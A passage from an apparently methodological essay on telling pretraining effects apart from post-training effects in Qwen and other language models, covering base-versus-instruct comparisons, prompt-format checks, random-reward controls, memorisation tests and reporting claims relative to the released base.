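and the base score drops out. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSS-Synth*, rely on this when they fine-tune Qwen3-8B-Base on their own instruction data for the humanities and social sciences and on 14 other datasets. Their conclusion that their data works best needs no assumption about what Qwen's pretraining contained. It may not hold for other starting points, so they repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

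Nutter and colleagues also made such a comparison, training one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on ordinary web text mixed with documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, and another on web text alone. They then gave both copies the same post-training on 200,000 examples. The copy trained on the documents scored 46 for animal welfare, and the other scored 29. Both copies started with the same Qwen pretraining, so the 17-point difference is an effect of the documents.

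The ordinary comparison between base and instruct models can still give a minimum for the full effect of assistant-like training. If instruction-like pretraining data raised the behaviour or left it unchanged, then B − N is at least 0, so T − N is at least T − B. A researcher who finds a 40-point increase from base to instruct can then say that assistant-like training added at least 40 points.

### Checks for a careful study

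The most basic check is to test the base checkpoint in several prompt formats, including the question alone. With only one format, a bad prompt can be mistaken for missing ability, which probably happened in much of the work on RLVR. Placeholder text in the prompt changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards did. The tuned model should be tested in all the same formats, since the best format for the base model may not be the best for the instruct model.

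A study should first report the base checkpoint's refusal and instruction-following rates. A low rate limits how much pretraining can have contributed to the behaviour, and a high one means that T − B captures only part of it. Peng and colleagues report the base's instruction-following score, averaged over two tests. Qwen3-8B-Base scores 31.2, their best fine-tuned version 47.7, and Alibaba's own assistant 56.1. Including the base also shows that some instruction datasets made it worse at following instructions. Their rebuilt version of the LongForm dataset lowered the score to 10.9.

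Repeating an experiment on another model family can show that a result isn't peculiar to Qwen. Shao and colleagues recommend this, and their finding about random rewards would have looked universal if they had tested only Qwen2.5-Math. Llama is a useful contrast, but Meta doesn't publish its training data. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers can search it for refusals or benchmark problems and check whether OLMo has the same weakness as Qwen.

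Researchers can run the same test on earlier checkpoints, where these exist, to see when a behaviour appeared. If it was present before mid-training, the mid-training data can't have created it. For Qwen, the nearest substitute is comparing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In Wu and colleagues' memorisation test, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6%, so the extra mathematical text probably accounts for much, but not all, of the memorisation.

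Studies of reinforcement learning need two further controls. One is a run with random rewards, which the lay summary of the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends as a diagnostic. If the random run gains as much as the real one, the reward's content can't explain the improvement. The other is a test set newer than the model, which rules out memorised answers.

Finally, claims about Qwen should include the phrase "relative to the released base", because no experiment on released Qwen weights can recover N. For example, post-training raised Qwen3.5-9B's refusals on GuidedBench by 2.5 points relative to the released base. Claiming that safety training accounts for 2.5 points of the model's refusals would require knowing how the model would have behaved without any assistant-like text in its pretraining.
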